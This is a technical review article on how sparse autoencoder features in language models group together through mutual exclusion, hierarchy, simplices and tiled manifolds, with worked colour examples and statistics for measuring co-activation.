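# Groups among sparse autoencoder features: mutual exclusion, hierarchy and shared concepts

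## Sparse autoencoder features and the question of how they group

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity, which nobody can read directly, as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Each item is called a feature, and many features have a meaning a person can name. For example, one fires on Arabic script and another on the digits in computer-encoded data. The full list is called the dictionary, and it may hold anywhere from a few hundred to tens of millions of features.

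An SAE produces separate features, but many of them seem to belong together. "Red", "blue" and "green" look like three values of one concept, colour, and the "blue" feature is of little use while a model processes the word "red". Researchers want to know whether such groups exist inside the model, how to find them among thousands of features, and how to tell them from by-products of SAE training.

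### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called its activations, so a layer of 512 neurons gives a point in a 512-dimensional space. Interpreting these activations one neuron at a time fails because single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

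Superposition is a common explanation for such neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Each feature gets a direction in the activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

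Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colour. Suppose a network has two dimensions and three colours to store. It can place them at the corners of a triangle:

$$\text{red}=(1,0),\qquad \text{green}=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \text{blue}=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A mixed colour is then a weighted sum of the three, but different mixtures can land on the same point. A dark red made of only one third red lands on $(1/3,0)$, and so does a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. The ambiguity disappears if no colour may use more than two of the three directions. Sparsity in this sense, with few features active at once, makes it possible to tell which features are present even when there are more features than dimensions. In this example, however, the network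 can no longer represent salmon or white, because they need all three directions.

Shi and colleagues work out how a network could read such a code. The network takes the inner product of the activation vector with each of the three directions, then applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. If only red is on, with strength $t$, the inner products are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, so ReLU leaves only red, with strength $t$. If all three are on equally, the vectors cancel and the result is the same as for no colour. Features that never occur together can therefore share dimensions without loss, and the values of a single attribute are natural candidates for this.

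An experiment with artificial data supports the same conclusion. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a small network trained on features that came in groups, where members of one group almost never occurred together. The network gave each group its own subspace, at right angles to the others. Two of the rarer groups overlapped only when the network had too few dimensions (ten, in one run), and reconstruction then got worse.

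### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

The features of a trained model are unknown, and an SAE is an attempt to estimate them from activations alone. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a learned matrix, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector by adding up one direction $d_i$ per feature, each scaled by that feature's activation:

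$$\hat{x}=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

$$L(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the total feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the SAE could activate thousands of features for every token, which would make them useless as an explanation.

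The L1 penalty also makes the activations of useful features too small. Later designs control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per token across a whole batch, so a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold.

Researchers measure the sparsity of an SAE, whatever its design, by its L0, the average number of features active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser code. For *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a 2024 forum post, Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features, a 128-fold increase, while L0 rose only from 35.2 to 43.9. The average feature was therefore active on about 4.6% of tokens in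 the smallest dictionary and less than 0.05% in the largest.

The standard training loss has no term for how features relate to each other. Its penalty adds up their activations one at a time. Reordering the features, along with their encoder rows and decoder directions, leaves the loss unchanged. Training in effect produces an unordered list that doesn't record that "red" and "blue" are both colours. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a limitation of the method, which treats features as a bag without internal structure even though their arrangement seems to reflect meaning and function. The paper leaves open how much this matters. A bag of features may be workable if only the relations between neighbouring features turn out to be important.

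Groups can appear in the activations even when the training objective does not include them. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) applies sparse coding, an older method related to the SAE, to the colours of natural images. The method assumes that its units activate independently, but in the fitted code the units for opposite hues, such as red and green, were never active together. This example of mutual exclusion involves images and only a handful of units, and a language model may behave differently.

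### Three relations between features

Mutual exclusion is a relation between firing patterns. Two features exclude each other if they are active together far less often than their separate firing rates would predict:

$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ active}) \ll P(i \text{ active})\cdot P(j \text{ active})$$

Features for "red" and "blue" would be an example of mutual exclusion if one counts token by token, though a sentence about a flag may well contain both words. Showing exclusion requires comparing how often two features fire together with how often each fires separately. Two unrelated features with the average firing rate of the largest GPT-2 dictionary above would fire together on about two tokens in ten million, so finding no joint firings in a million tokens is very weak evidence that they exclude each other.

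The relation of parent and child also concerns firing, but it has a direction. A "colour" feature should be active wherever "red" is active, and in other places too. The natural measure is activation coverage, the share of the child's activations on which the proposed parent is active as well:

$$\text{coverage}=P(\text{parent active}\mid\text{child active})$$

A clean hierarchy has a coverage close to 1. Real dictionaries often have lower coverage, partly because of absorption, in which a general feature does not activate where a more specific one represents its direction instead.

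Several features share a low-dimensional subspace if their decoder directions $d_i$ lie close to a plane, or to another space with fewer dimensions than there are features. For example, the three directions in the triangle of red, green and blue lie in two dimensions.

None of these relations guarantees another. Features for Korean text and for HTTP requests may rarely fire on the same token, but they share no concept. In the triangle, purple activates both red and blue, so those two share a plane without excluding each other. Anyone who claims that some features form a group should therefore specify which relation they mean.

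A circuit, unlike a group, describes how one feature influences another as the computation passes through the layers. Researchers trace circuits with tools such as transcoders, which are sparse replacements for a part of the model that approximate what that part computes. They then estimate how much an early feature contributes to a later one. An early "red" feature might increase the activation of a later "stop sign" feature, which would link them in a circuit without making them values of one concept. "Red" and "blue" may form a group even if neither influences the other. Influence can also pass through the text. Bricken and colleagues describe features that make a certain token more likely, and that token then activates a different feature at the next position.

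### Where the question came from

Bricken and colleagues found groups of features when they compared SAE dictionaries of different sizes. They trained the SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The researchers called this feature splitting.

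Of the three base64 features in the middle dictionary, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it fired on strings that decode to readable text. The digit feature also differed in its effect on the model's predictions, giving less weight to digits as the next token. This split, at least, reflected a difference that matters to the model's task, because a lone digit in the model's input is never followed by another digit. The software that cuts text into tokens would have merged the two.

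Bricken and colleagues linked features across dictionary sizes by how similarly they fired. The resulting graph was more complicated than a tree, because features could merge as well as split from one size to the next. For example, "red wine" might descend from both "red" and "drinks". They conjectured that a model has some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster. On this view, a larger dictionary shows the same clusters in finer detail.

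The forum post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* uses artificial data that pair one of five colours with one of three shapes, following an example by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah. Colours therefore exclude one another by construction. The SAEs found combinations like "green circle" rather than separate colours and shapes. Such combinations are harder to group, because "green circle" excludes "green triangle" and "red circle" equally, so exclusion alone cannot show which of the two shares its colour.

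By 2024 a fair number of researchers suspected that SAE features had further structure, and *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists several who had said so. In the same period, Bussmann and Leask began by showing that widening a dictionary does more than split existing features. They compared decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no counterpart above 0.7 in the smallest. Adding these to the smallest dictionary, one at a time, improved its reconstruction in 628 cases. Of the other 879 features, 598 made it worse, mostly because the smallest dictionary already held their information in a coarser form. They admit that the 0.7 threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

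A reader of the post then asked whether the finer features are alternatives or corners of a space that the model fills with mixtures, as red, green and blue are for colour. He proposed checking how often the split features occur together, and suggested the days of the week as a test. He guessed that one weekday feature would first split into three, enough to span a plane, and then into seven. The authors replied with an early result in which a single weekday feature in the 768-feature SAE did split into individual days in the SAE with 49,152 features, and its direction was close to the mean of theirs. The predicted stage of three did not appear in that form, since the intermediate features each covered several days.

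The parent sits near the mean of the seven day directions. If those directions were spaced evenly around zero, their mean would be zero, so the days must share a "weekday" component, to which each day adds its own. But this result comes from a preview in a comment thread and covers one family of features in one small model.

The same summer, the interpretability team of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a list of project ideas that set out much of the later agenda. One question was whether splitting has a structure of its own. For example, if "mathematics" and "physics" each split off a feature for topology, the step from the general feature to the topological one might be the same in both cases. Another question was whether the geometry reflects the fact that every bird is an animal but not every animal is a bird. A third was whether features lie in one large space or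 in several separate subspaces. One space of $d$ dimensions can store more features than two of $d/2$, but the two smaller spaces allow more features to be active at once.

The list also gave a simpler reason that features might exclude each other. An SAE feature fires only on the positive side of its direction, so a quantity with two ends, such as dark to light, would need two features pointing in opposite directions, and these would automatically exclude each other. A commenter checked an SAE with 256,000 features trained on GPT-4 and found only 286 that had a partner with a cosine similarity below −0.9. Nearly exact opposites therefore explain exclusion for few of the features in that SAE.

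The list offered two explanations for splitting. A feature might be continuous, and the SAE cuts it into more pieces as the dictionary gets wider. Or the model might have a finite number of closely related features, which a small dictionary lumps together. Hue may be an example of the first and the days of the week of the second. One commenter objected that these are the same explanation, because numbers in a computer are discrete and enough discrete values are effectively a continuum. He is right when there are very many values, but the explanations differ when there are few, since the days of the week should stop splitting at seven and a continuous hue has no such stopping point.

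Later work has made that test harder to rely on. Shi and colleagues report that, on artificial data from two clusters in 100 dimensions, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of sparsity penalties. An SAE may therefore keep splitting features when there is no further structure to find. They also describe a property in GPT-2 small that has only two possible values but was spread over at least ten features. These features fired on small and mostly separate sets of prompts, much as the values of a shared concept would, but the sets had no recognisable meaning.

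## What could lie behind a set of mutually exclusive features

Suppose an SAE dictionary contains eight features, for red, orange, yellow, green, cyan, blue, violet and magenta, and hardly any token activates two of them. The model may represent colour as a categorical variable with eight values, or it may represent hue as a continuous quantity, which the SAE has divided into eight ranges. Or the underlying concepts may overlap in the model, and the features may be mutually exclusive only because of SAE training. The three explanations predict different angles between the decoder directions, different overlaps in firing and different changes when the dictionary is widened.

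### A categorical variable at the corners of a simplex

The values of a categorical variable have no order, and no two are closer together than any other two. They match the corners of a simplex, which are all equally far apart. Three values form an equilateral triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and eight form a seven-dimensional simplex.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect simplices in language models. They represent a concept such as colour by the convex hull of the vectors for its values, which is the set of all weighted averages of those vectors. They prove that the hull for $k$ values is a simplex of $k-1$ dimensions if, for every way of dividing probability among the values, some internal state of the model produces that division.

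Colour words show why fewer dimensions would not be enough. Suppose the model scores each colour word by the inner product of its vector with the internal state, then turns the scores into probabilities. If violet's vector lay exactly halfway between those of red and blue, its score would always be the average of theirs, so violet could never be more probable than both. Placing the eight hues on a circle avoids this problem, but then any state that gives red and its opposite, cyan, equal scores either scores all eight hues equally or scores yellow or violet above both. A model that has to predict "either red or cyan" therefore needs more than two dimensions.

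Park and colleagues use "simplex" loosely. Their theorem guarantees the number of dimensions, but the distances between corners may differ, so orange could still lie nearer to red than to blue. Work on classifiers provides separate support for equal distances. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews a result by Papyan and colleagues, called neural collapse, in which the categories of a classification network converge on the corners of a simplex at its final layer. It also cites later work that extends the result to next-token prediction. This argument is weaker for middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs.

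The theory also covers hierarchy. The vector for a general concept is orthogonal to the step from that concept to a more specific one below it. For example, "red" is the sum of a "colour" vector and an orthogonal step from "colour" to "red". The values below "colour" form a simplex in the space orthogonal to the "colour" vector, and Park and colleagues build larger concepts by combining such simplices level by level. This agrees with the early result on weekdays in GPT-2 small, where the general feature pointed close to the mean of the separate days. However, Park and colleagues use a technical definition of orthogonality, so ordinary cosines between SAE decoder directions need not reproduce it exactly.

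For evidence, Park and colleagues used Google's Gemma model to estimate vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Their conference slides compare the cosines between these vectors with the distances between concepts in the WordNet tree, and with the cosines between shuffled vectors. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the interpretation, reporting that the same orthogonality and shapes appear practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason for them.

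In a space with thousands of dimensions, eight vectors chosen at random also form a nearly regular simplex. They are almost equally far apart, and they span seven dimensions once their mean is subtracted. Finding a simplex is therefore weak evidence for a categorical variable, although failing to find one would count against it.

### A continuous manifold cut into tiles

Hue has an order that closes on itself, and between any two hues there is another. A natural representation would be a circle, which is a simple example of a manifold, a curved, low-dimensional shape in activation space along which a concept varies. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ask what an SAE does with such shapes. They start from a model of activations that they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

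$$x=\sum_{i\in S} g_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present on a token, $m_i$ is a position on the manifold of concept $i$, and $g_i$ places that position in activation space. A token for a large red ball might combine a point on the hue manifold with a point on a size manifold. If every manifold is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the usual picture of one direction per concept. Bhalla and colleagues offer the mixture as an aid to reasoning and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

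One number is enough to state a position on a circle, but the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of features reconstructs every point on it, and the group has no more features than the surrounding space has dimensions. For hue, two features could act as coordinate axes, with different strengths for red, green and blue. Since SAE activations cannot be negative, this works only if an offset places the whole circle inside the wedge between the two feature directions.

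In capture, the features of a group fire together, so a search for mutual exclusion would miss them. No single feature in the group would mean "red".

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows if the dictionary contains a group that spans the right space, the reconstruction is accurate, and the absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$. Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space, so the limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a shape in three dimensions. Dictionaries with many split features will often exceed this limit, because split features can point in similar directions. The proof also assumes an idealised procedure for choosing activations in place of the trained encoder.

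An SAE can instead tile the manifold, so that several features each cover one region of it. The authors distinguish two forms of tiling:

- In shattering, each region has its own feature and the regions hardly overlap. Moving around the hue circle switches off "red", then switches on "orange", and so on. The features exclude one another.
- In dilution, several features fire for every region, and the set of active features changes gradually along the manifold. Features for the same region fire together, while those for distant regions exclude each other. The group can be ten times larger than the number of dimensions, or more.

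They summarise a group by the average sign of its pairwise couplings, which they estimate with an Ising model, a statistical model of which features fire together. The average is close to +1 for capture, close to −1 for shattering, and in between for dilution. Mutual exclusion across a whole group is therefore evidence of shattering specifically, and the absence of mutual exclusion does not rule out a manifold.

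In a test on artificial data, each data point combined four of 48 known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs with 512 features came closest to capturing the manifolds when $k$, the number of active features, was about four. With fewer active features, the SAE used the same features for unrelated manifolds, and with many more, it activated redundant features at every point. The same manifolds therefore produced different groups depending on $k$, which the researcher chooses.

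The L1 penalty helps explain why an SAE would tile a circle. If a point on a circle of radius 1 lies halfway between two decoder directions that are an angle $\phi$ apart, the SAE can reconstruct it exactly with a total activation of $1/\cos(\phi/2)$. This total is 1.41 with four evenly spaced directions, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Each additional direction therefore reduces the L1 penalty, but by an amount that shrinks quickly.

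Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this pattern in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* when they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. The loss fell gradually as the dictionary grew, levelling off only after the SAE had used dozens of features on the circle. The authors worried that common manifolds could use up features that rarer concepts need. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct concepts because a single common manifold took up so many of the features.

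The simulation assumes a particular rate of improvement, and Michaud and colleagues do not know whether it holds for real manifolds. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped tiling early. Colour may behave this way if pale colours lie closer to the centre than vivid ones. An SAE would then split a continuous hue into only a few features, as it does with a categorical variable.

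### The colour manifold in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues looked for the shape that colours form in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 4,096 dimensions per layer. They gave it about 900 prompts of the form "hex code X is for the colour", where a hex code is a six-character string specifying amounts of red, green and blue light, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The colours formed a paraboloid, a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension.

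To test whether the model uses this geometry, they grouped the activations by hue and averaged each group to get its centroid. They then moved one prompt's activation in small steps from each centroid to the next and recorded the model's probabilities for seven colour words, from red to purple. The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the path.

The model's output therefore depends on position in this space. The experiment is weaker evidence for a continuum, because the centroids already followed the order of the hues, and probabilities would also change smoothly on a straight path between two corners of a simplex. A path directly from red to yellow would better distinguish a continuum from a simplex. If the model again scores each colour by an inner product, orange becomes the most likely colour along this path when the eight hues lie evenly on a circle, but not when they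 form a simplex. On a circle of radius 1, orange scores 0.71 at the halfway point, and red and yellow score 0.50 each. On a simplex of the same size, orange scores −0.14 there, and red and yellow score 0.43 each.

The prompts also make a continuous result more likely, because hex codes sample the range of colours finely. The model might represent the word "red" in ordinary text differently.

In the same study, Bhalla and colleagues tested how SAEs represent these manifolds, training five SAE designs on layer 19 with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 features. For each manifold, they added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. The share of variation explained kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, then levelled off. The SAEs had therefore not captured the manifolds in just a few features.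 This result is an average over manifolds and designs, so it does not give a separate count for colour.

Individual features did respond to limited regions. Weekday features were selective for single days. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Features on the colour manifold had mixed selectivity and did not divide the hues cleanly. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. If that holds generally, searching only for exclusion would miss much of the continuous structure in a model.

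### Exclusion that comes from training

SAE training can also produce exclusive features from concepts that occur together in the model. Suppose a model represents a red token as the sum of a "colour" vector and a "red" vector, both of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with one feature for each needs a total activation of 2 to reconstruct the token. A single feature in the direction of their sum needs only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours a dictionary in which the "red" feature includes the colour component and the "colour" feature stays off on red tokens. This kind of absorption turns a parent and its child into features that never fire together.

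Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general condition that such results follow from. Divide the activation of each feature $j$ by its average over all tokens, and call the result $u_j(x)$. Then pick a feature $i$ and keep only the tokens on which it is off. At an optimum of the training loss, the directions and activations must satisfy

$$\big(1-\cos\theta_{i1},\;1-\cos\theta_{i2},\;\dots\big)\in\text{convex hull of }\{u(x): f_i(x)=0\}$$

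where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the decoder directions of features $i$ and $j$. If the condition fails, a small change to the activations of feature $i$ lowers the loss, so the dictionary is not at an optimum.

In a strictly nested pair such as "colour" (feature $i$) and "red" (feature $j$), "red" never fires while "colour" is off, so $u_j$ is zero on all tokens where "colour" is off. The condition then requires a cosine of exactly 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a general feature and a strictly nested specific one that point in different directions.

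Exclusive features easily satisfy the pairwise condition. Suppose "blue" fires with constant strength on one token in a thousand, and "red" is off on all of those tokens. Then $u_j$ is 1,000 on those tokens, and the allowed range for $1-\cos\theta_{ij}$ runs from 0 to 1,000, while its value is at most 2. Features that fire independently usually satisfy the condition too. The condition therefore explains why nested concepts turn into exclusive features, but it does not predict that features in general will be mutually exclusive.

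A very wide dictionary can also make features mutually exclusive. Whenever a token activates two features that point in different directions, a single feature aligned with that token could reconstruct it just as well with less total activation. Dorrell shows that with unlimited width, some optimal dictionary has at most one active feature per token, so all its features exclude one another however the model represents information. Real SAEs, such as those of Bussmann and Leask, are far from this limit, with dozens of features active on an average token.

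Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 features trained on GPT-2 small. He checked about 14 million ordered pairs, drawn from 3,700 frequently active features, and found no violations on the kind of text used in training. He found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, mostly in nested pairs. For example, a feature that responds to French words in English text is active so widely in French text that some grammatical features are active only where it is.

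The pairwise test is easy to pass, because one token where the child is active and the parent is off can be enough. A parent and child with an activation coverage of 99% could still appear in a trained dictionary. The theory assumes an L1 penalty and an encoder that finds the best possible activations, so it does not strictly cover TopK or JumpReLU designs.

The encoder itself can make features mutually exclusive. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the region of activation space in which each feature fires. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK SAE, only a fixed number of features can fire at once, and the regions depend on angles. An "orange" feature might fire weakly on red tokens in a ReLU SAE but be cut off in a TopK SAE because other features are stronger. "Red" and "orange" would then exclude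 each other in the TopK SAE but not in the ReLU SAE, even though both SAEs describe the same model.

### Eight colours worked through

The geometric predictions become concrete for the eight colour features. Assume first that their decoder directions have length 1 and add up to zero, so that nothing common to all colours remains. On a simplex, all pairs have the same cosine $c$. The squared length of the sum is $8+56c$, since there are eight vectors and 56 ordered pairs. Setting it to zero gives

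$$c=-\tfrac{1}{7}\approx-0.14$$

On a circle, the eight hues are 45° apart. Red has a cosine of 0.71 with its neighbours orange and magenta, 0 with yellow and violet, −0.71 with green and blue, and −1 with cyan. These seven values average −1/7, the same as for a simplex, so telling the two shapes apart requires looking at the spread of the cosines or the number of dimensions. The points of the simplex vary equally in seven dimensions, while those on the circle vary in only two.

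Real colour features would probably also share a "colour" component, as in Park and colleagues' account of hierarchy and in the absorption example above. If this component makes up half of each vector's squared length and is at right angles to the rest, the new cosine is the average of 1 and the old one:

$$\cos\theta_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos\theta_{\text{old}}$$

Every pair on the simplex now has a cosine of about 0.43. On the circle, the values are about 0.85 for neighbours, 0.50 and 0.15 at the next two distances, and 0 for opposites. Red and cyan are now orthogonal, as two unrelated features would be. A researcher who groups features only by high cosine could therefore group red with orange and leave out cyan, although all three lie on the same circle.

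Subtracting the mean of the eight vectors restores the original angles, but it also removes the shared component, which distinguishes the colour simplex from eight arbitrary features. Eight unrelated features in 4,096 dimensions have cosines close to 0, typically within about 0.02, but after the same subtraction their cosines are also close to −0.14.

Even a shared component does not show that the features are real values of one property. If an SAE splits one feature into eight arbitrary pieces, the pieces share the direction of the original, and their small differences may point in unrelated directions. The result is again a simplex with a shared component. The scattered two-valued property that Shi and colleagues describe in GPT-2 small might look like this. One can tell such pieces from real values only by their meaning, their effect on the model, or whether they reappear when the SAE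 is retrained.

Dorrell's condition does not decide between the shapes either. For exclusive categories, it reduces to the requirement that, for every colour $i$,

$$\sum_{j\ne i} q_j\,(1-\cos\theta_{ij})\le 1$$

where $q_j$ is the share of tokens with colour $j$, and some tokens have no colour. If all eight colours are equally common, with share $q$, the sum is $8q$ for both the simplex and the circle. With the shared component it is $4q$ for both. Since the eight shares add up to less than 1, every one of these arrangements passes.

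Real colours will not fit any of these shapes exactly. Orange may be closer to red than to blue even if the model treats the colours as separate words, which would give a simplex with unequal sides. A concept with a fixed number of values can also lie on a circle, as the seven weekdays do in Llama-3.1-8B, so the number of values does not determine the shape of the group. Decoder directions can be less orderly than the underlying manifold. Bhalla and colleagues compared colour, weekday and temperature features and found that cosine similarities between decoder directions did not separate the three concepts.

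The table gives the predictions for the eight colours under ideal conditions. If the features come from a manifold, retraining may divide it at different points, because many tilings describe it equally well.

| What to examine | Categorical variable | Tiled manifold | Training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing together | Rare for all pairs alike | Some overlap between neighbours, little between distant hues; mixed under dilution | Rare, often because a general feature has gaps where a specific one fires |
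| Cosines, if half the squared length is shared | All about 0.43 | About 0.85 for neighbours, falling to 0 for opposites | No fixed value; high and even for pieces of one feature |
| Cosines after subtracting the mean | All about −0.14 | From 0.71 to −1 | No fixed pattern, but can imitate a simplex |
| Dimensions after subtracting the mean | Seven | Two for hue, three if lightness also varies | Up to seven |
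| Halfway from red to yellow | Orange stays unlikely | Orange becomes most likely | No prediction |
| Wider dictionary | Splitting should stop at eight | Finer hues, unless tiling stops early | More pieces, without a clear difference in meaning |
| Retrained SAE | The same eight values | The same shape, perhaps with different boundaries | Different pieces |

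## Measuring exclusion and co-activation between features

It is hard to tell whether "red" and "blue" features exclude each other by comparing how often they fire together with how often they would by chance. Most features are so rare that chance alone would produce almost no joint firings, and both SAEs and counting methods can create exclusion unrelated to the concepts.

### Joint firings of rare features

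Suppose "red" and "blue" each fire on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens. If they fire independently, the expected number of joint firings is

$$1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}=1$$

The actual count varies around this expected value of 1 and is zero with probability $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, so observing no joint firings is only weak evidence of exclusion. Bringing that probability below 5% requires an expected count of 3, which takes 3 million tokens.

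Searching a whole dictionary requires far more text. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs. If the features in every pair fired independently, with 3 joint firings expected per pair, about 27 million pairs would still have none. The expected count would have to reach 20 to reduce that number to about one.

In a forum post, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often pairs of features fired together in SAEs of several sizes trained on GPT-2 small, and compared this with how often they would if they fired independently. Some pairs fired together more often than expected, and many did so much less often. The second result is hard to interpret for wide SAEs. About 30 of the 49,152 features in their widest SAE were active on an average token, so two independent features with the average firing rate would be expected to fire together 0.76 times in their sample of 2 million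 tokens. Nearly half of such pairs would never fire together in the sample, just by chance.

The same count can be informative in a narrower context. Suppose a "colour" feature fires on 10,000 tokens, and "red" and "blue" each fire on a tenth of those tokens and nowhere else. If "red" and "blue" were independent within this context, they would fire together on about 100 tokens, and the probability of seeing no joint firings would be below $10^{-43}$. Seeing none is therefore strong evidence that the two fire together less often than chance on colour tokens.

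The joint count is still zero and only the prediction has changed, so the choice of context matters. If ten features fire independently, each on 1,000 tokens, a "parent" that fires whenever at least one of them does is active on about 10,000 tokens. The calculation again predicts 100 joint firings per pair, but these features produce only about one. They look exclusive because the context leaves out the tokens where all ten are inactive. *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score in the Ising model* deals with a related bias, which appears when an analysis keeps only cases with at least a certain number of variables switched on. A safer context, such as every token in a set of passages about paint, would not depend on the features at all.

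### Measures that take one pair at a time

Decoder cosine similarity needs no text, because it compares only the directions of two features:

$$\cos\theta_{ij}=\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that SAE features which together represent one multi-dimensional concept should have decoder directions with high cosine similarity, so clustering those directions would find the features. Bhalla and colleagues disagree, because two features that act as the coordinate axes of a hue circle may be at right angles, and features that each cover a separate part of a manifold need not point in similar directions.

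*The Geometry of Concepts* reports that in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, features with higher cosine similarity tend to fire in the same stretches of text, though the relation is weaker in the first layer than in the middle of the model. But cosine similarity cannot show whether two features exclude each other, and it depends on the SAE design. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained several designs on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts. In Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, sibling concepts had negative cosines, although their true directions did not.

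Conditional co-activation is the share of one feature's activations on which another is also active. If $n_j$ is the number of tokens on which feature $j$ fires, and $n_{ij}$ the number on which both fire, then

$$P(i\mid j)=\frac{n_{ij}}{n_j}$$

Activation coverage is this measure with the parent as $i$ and the child as $j$. The measure does not correct for how common feature $i$ is. A feature active on 30% of all tokens scores 0.3 with every unrelated partner. "Red" and "blue" score 0.001 if they are independent and 0 if they exclude each other. A high score can reveal features that work together, but a low score is weak evidence of exclusion because it may only mean that feature $i$ is rare.

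Clarke and colleagues reduced the influence of very common features by using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the joint count by the number of tokens on which at least one of the two fires:

$$\text{Jaccard}_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i+n_j-n_{ij}}$$

This lowers the scores of nested pairs. "Red" scores 0.1 with "colour" in the example above, although "colour" fires on every red token. The overlap coefficient, another measure that *The Geometry of Concepts* tries, divides by the smaller of the two counts, so it gives this pair a score of 1.

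Correlation also takes account of how strongly the features fire. With $\mu$ for the mean activation over all tokens and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, it is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\text{mean}(f_i f_j)-\mu_i\mu_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}$$

When activations are only on or off, the correlation between two features is the phi coefficient. It can in principle reach −1, but for rare features its lowest possible value is close to zero. If "red" and "blue" never fire together, their phi coefficient is −0.001, which is no larger in size than the random error of a correlation measured on a million tokens. When activations vary in strength, the correlation is even closer to zero.

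Correlations between activation strengths can also mislead. In a comment on the forum post *Broken Latents*, Clarke describes features for single weekdays that share some tokens with a parent feature. When parent and child are both active, each fires at roughly half strength. Among the tokens where the child fires, it would then fire more strongly when the parent is inactive, so the correlation would be negative even though the two features often fire together.

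Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the joint firing rate directly with the rate under independence:

$$\text{PMI}_{ij}=\log\frac{P(i\text{ and }j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero for independent features, positive for features that fire together more often than chance, and negative for features that do so less often. Unlike conditional co-activation, it corrects for both features' firing rates. However, if two features never fire together, their PMI is minus infinity, whether the expected count under independence was 1 or 100. Adding one half to the observed count avoids this and gives −0.7 for an expected count of 1 and −5.3 for 100 (with natural logarithms, as throughout).

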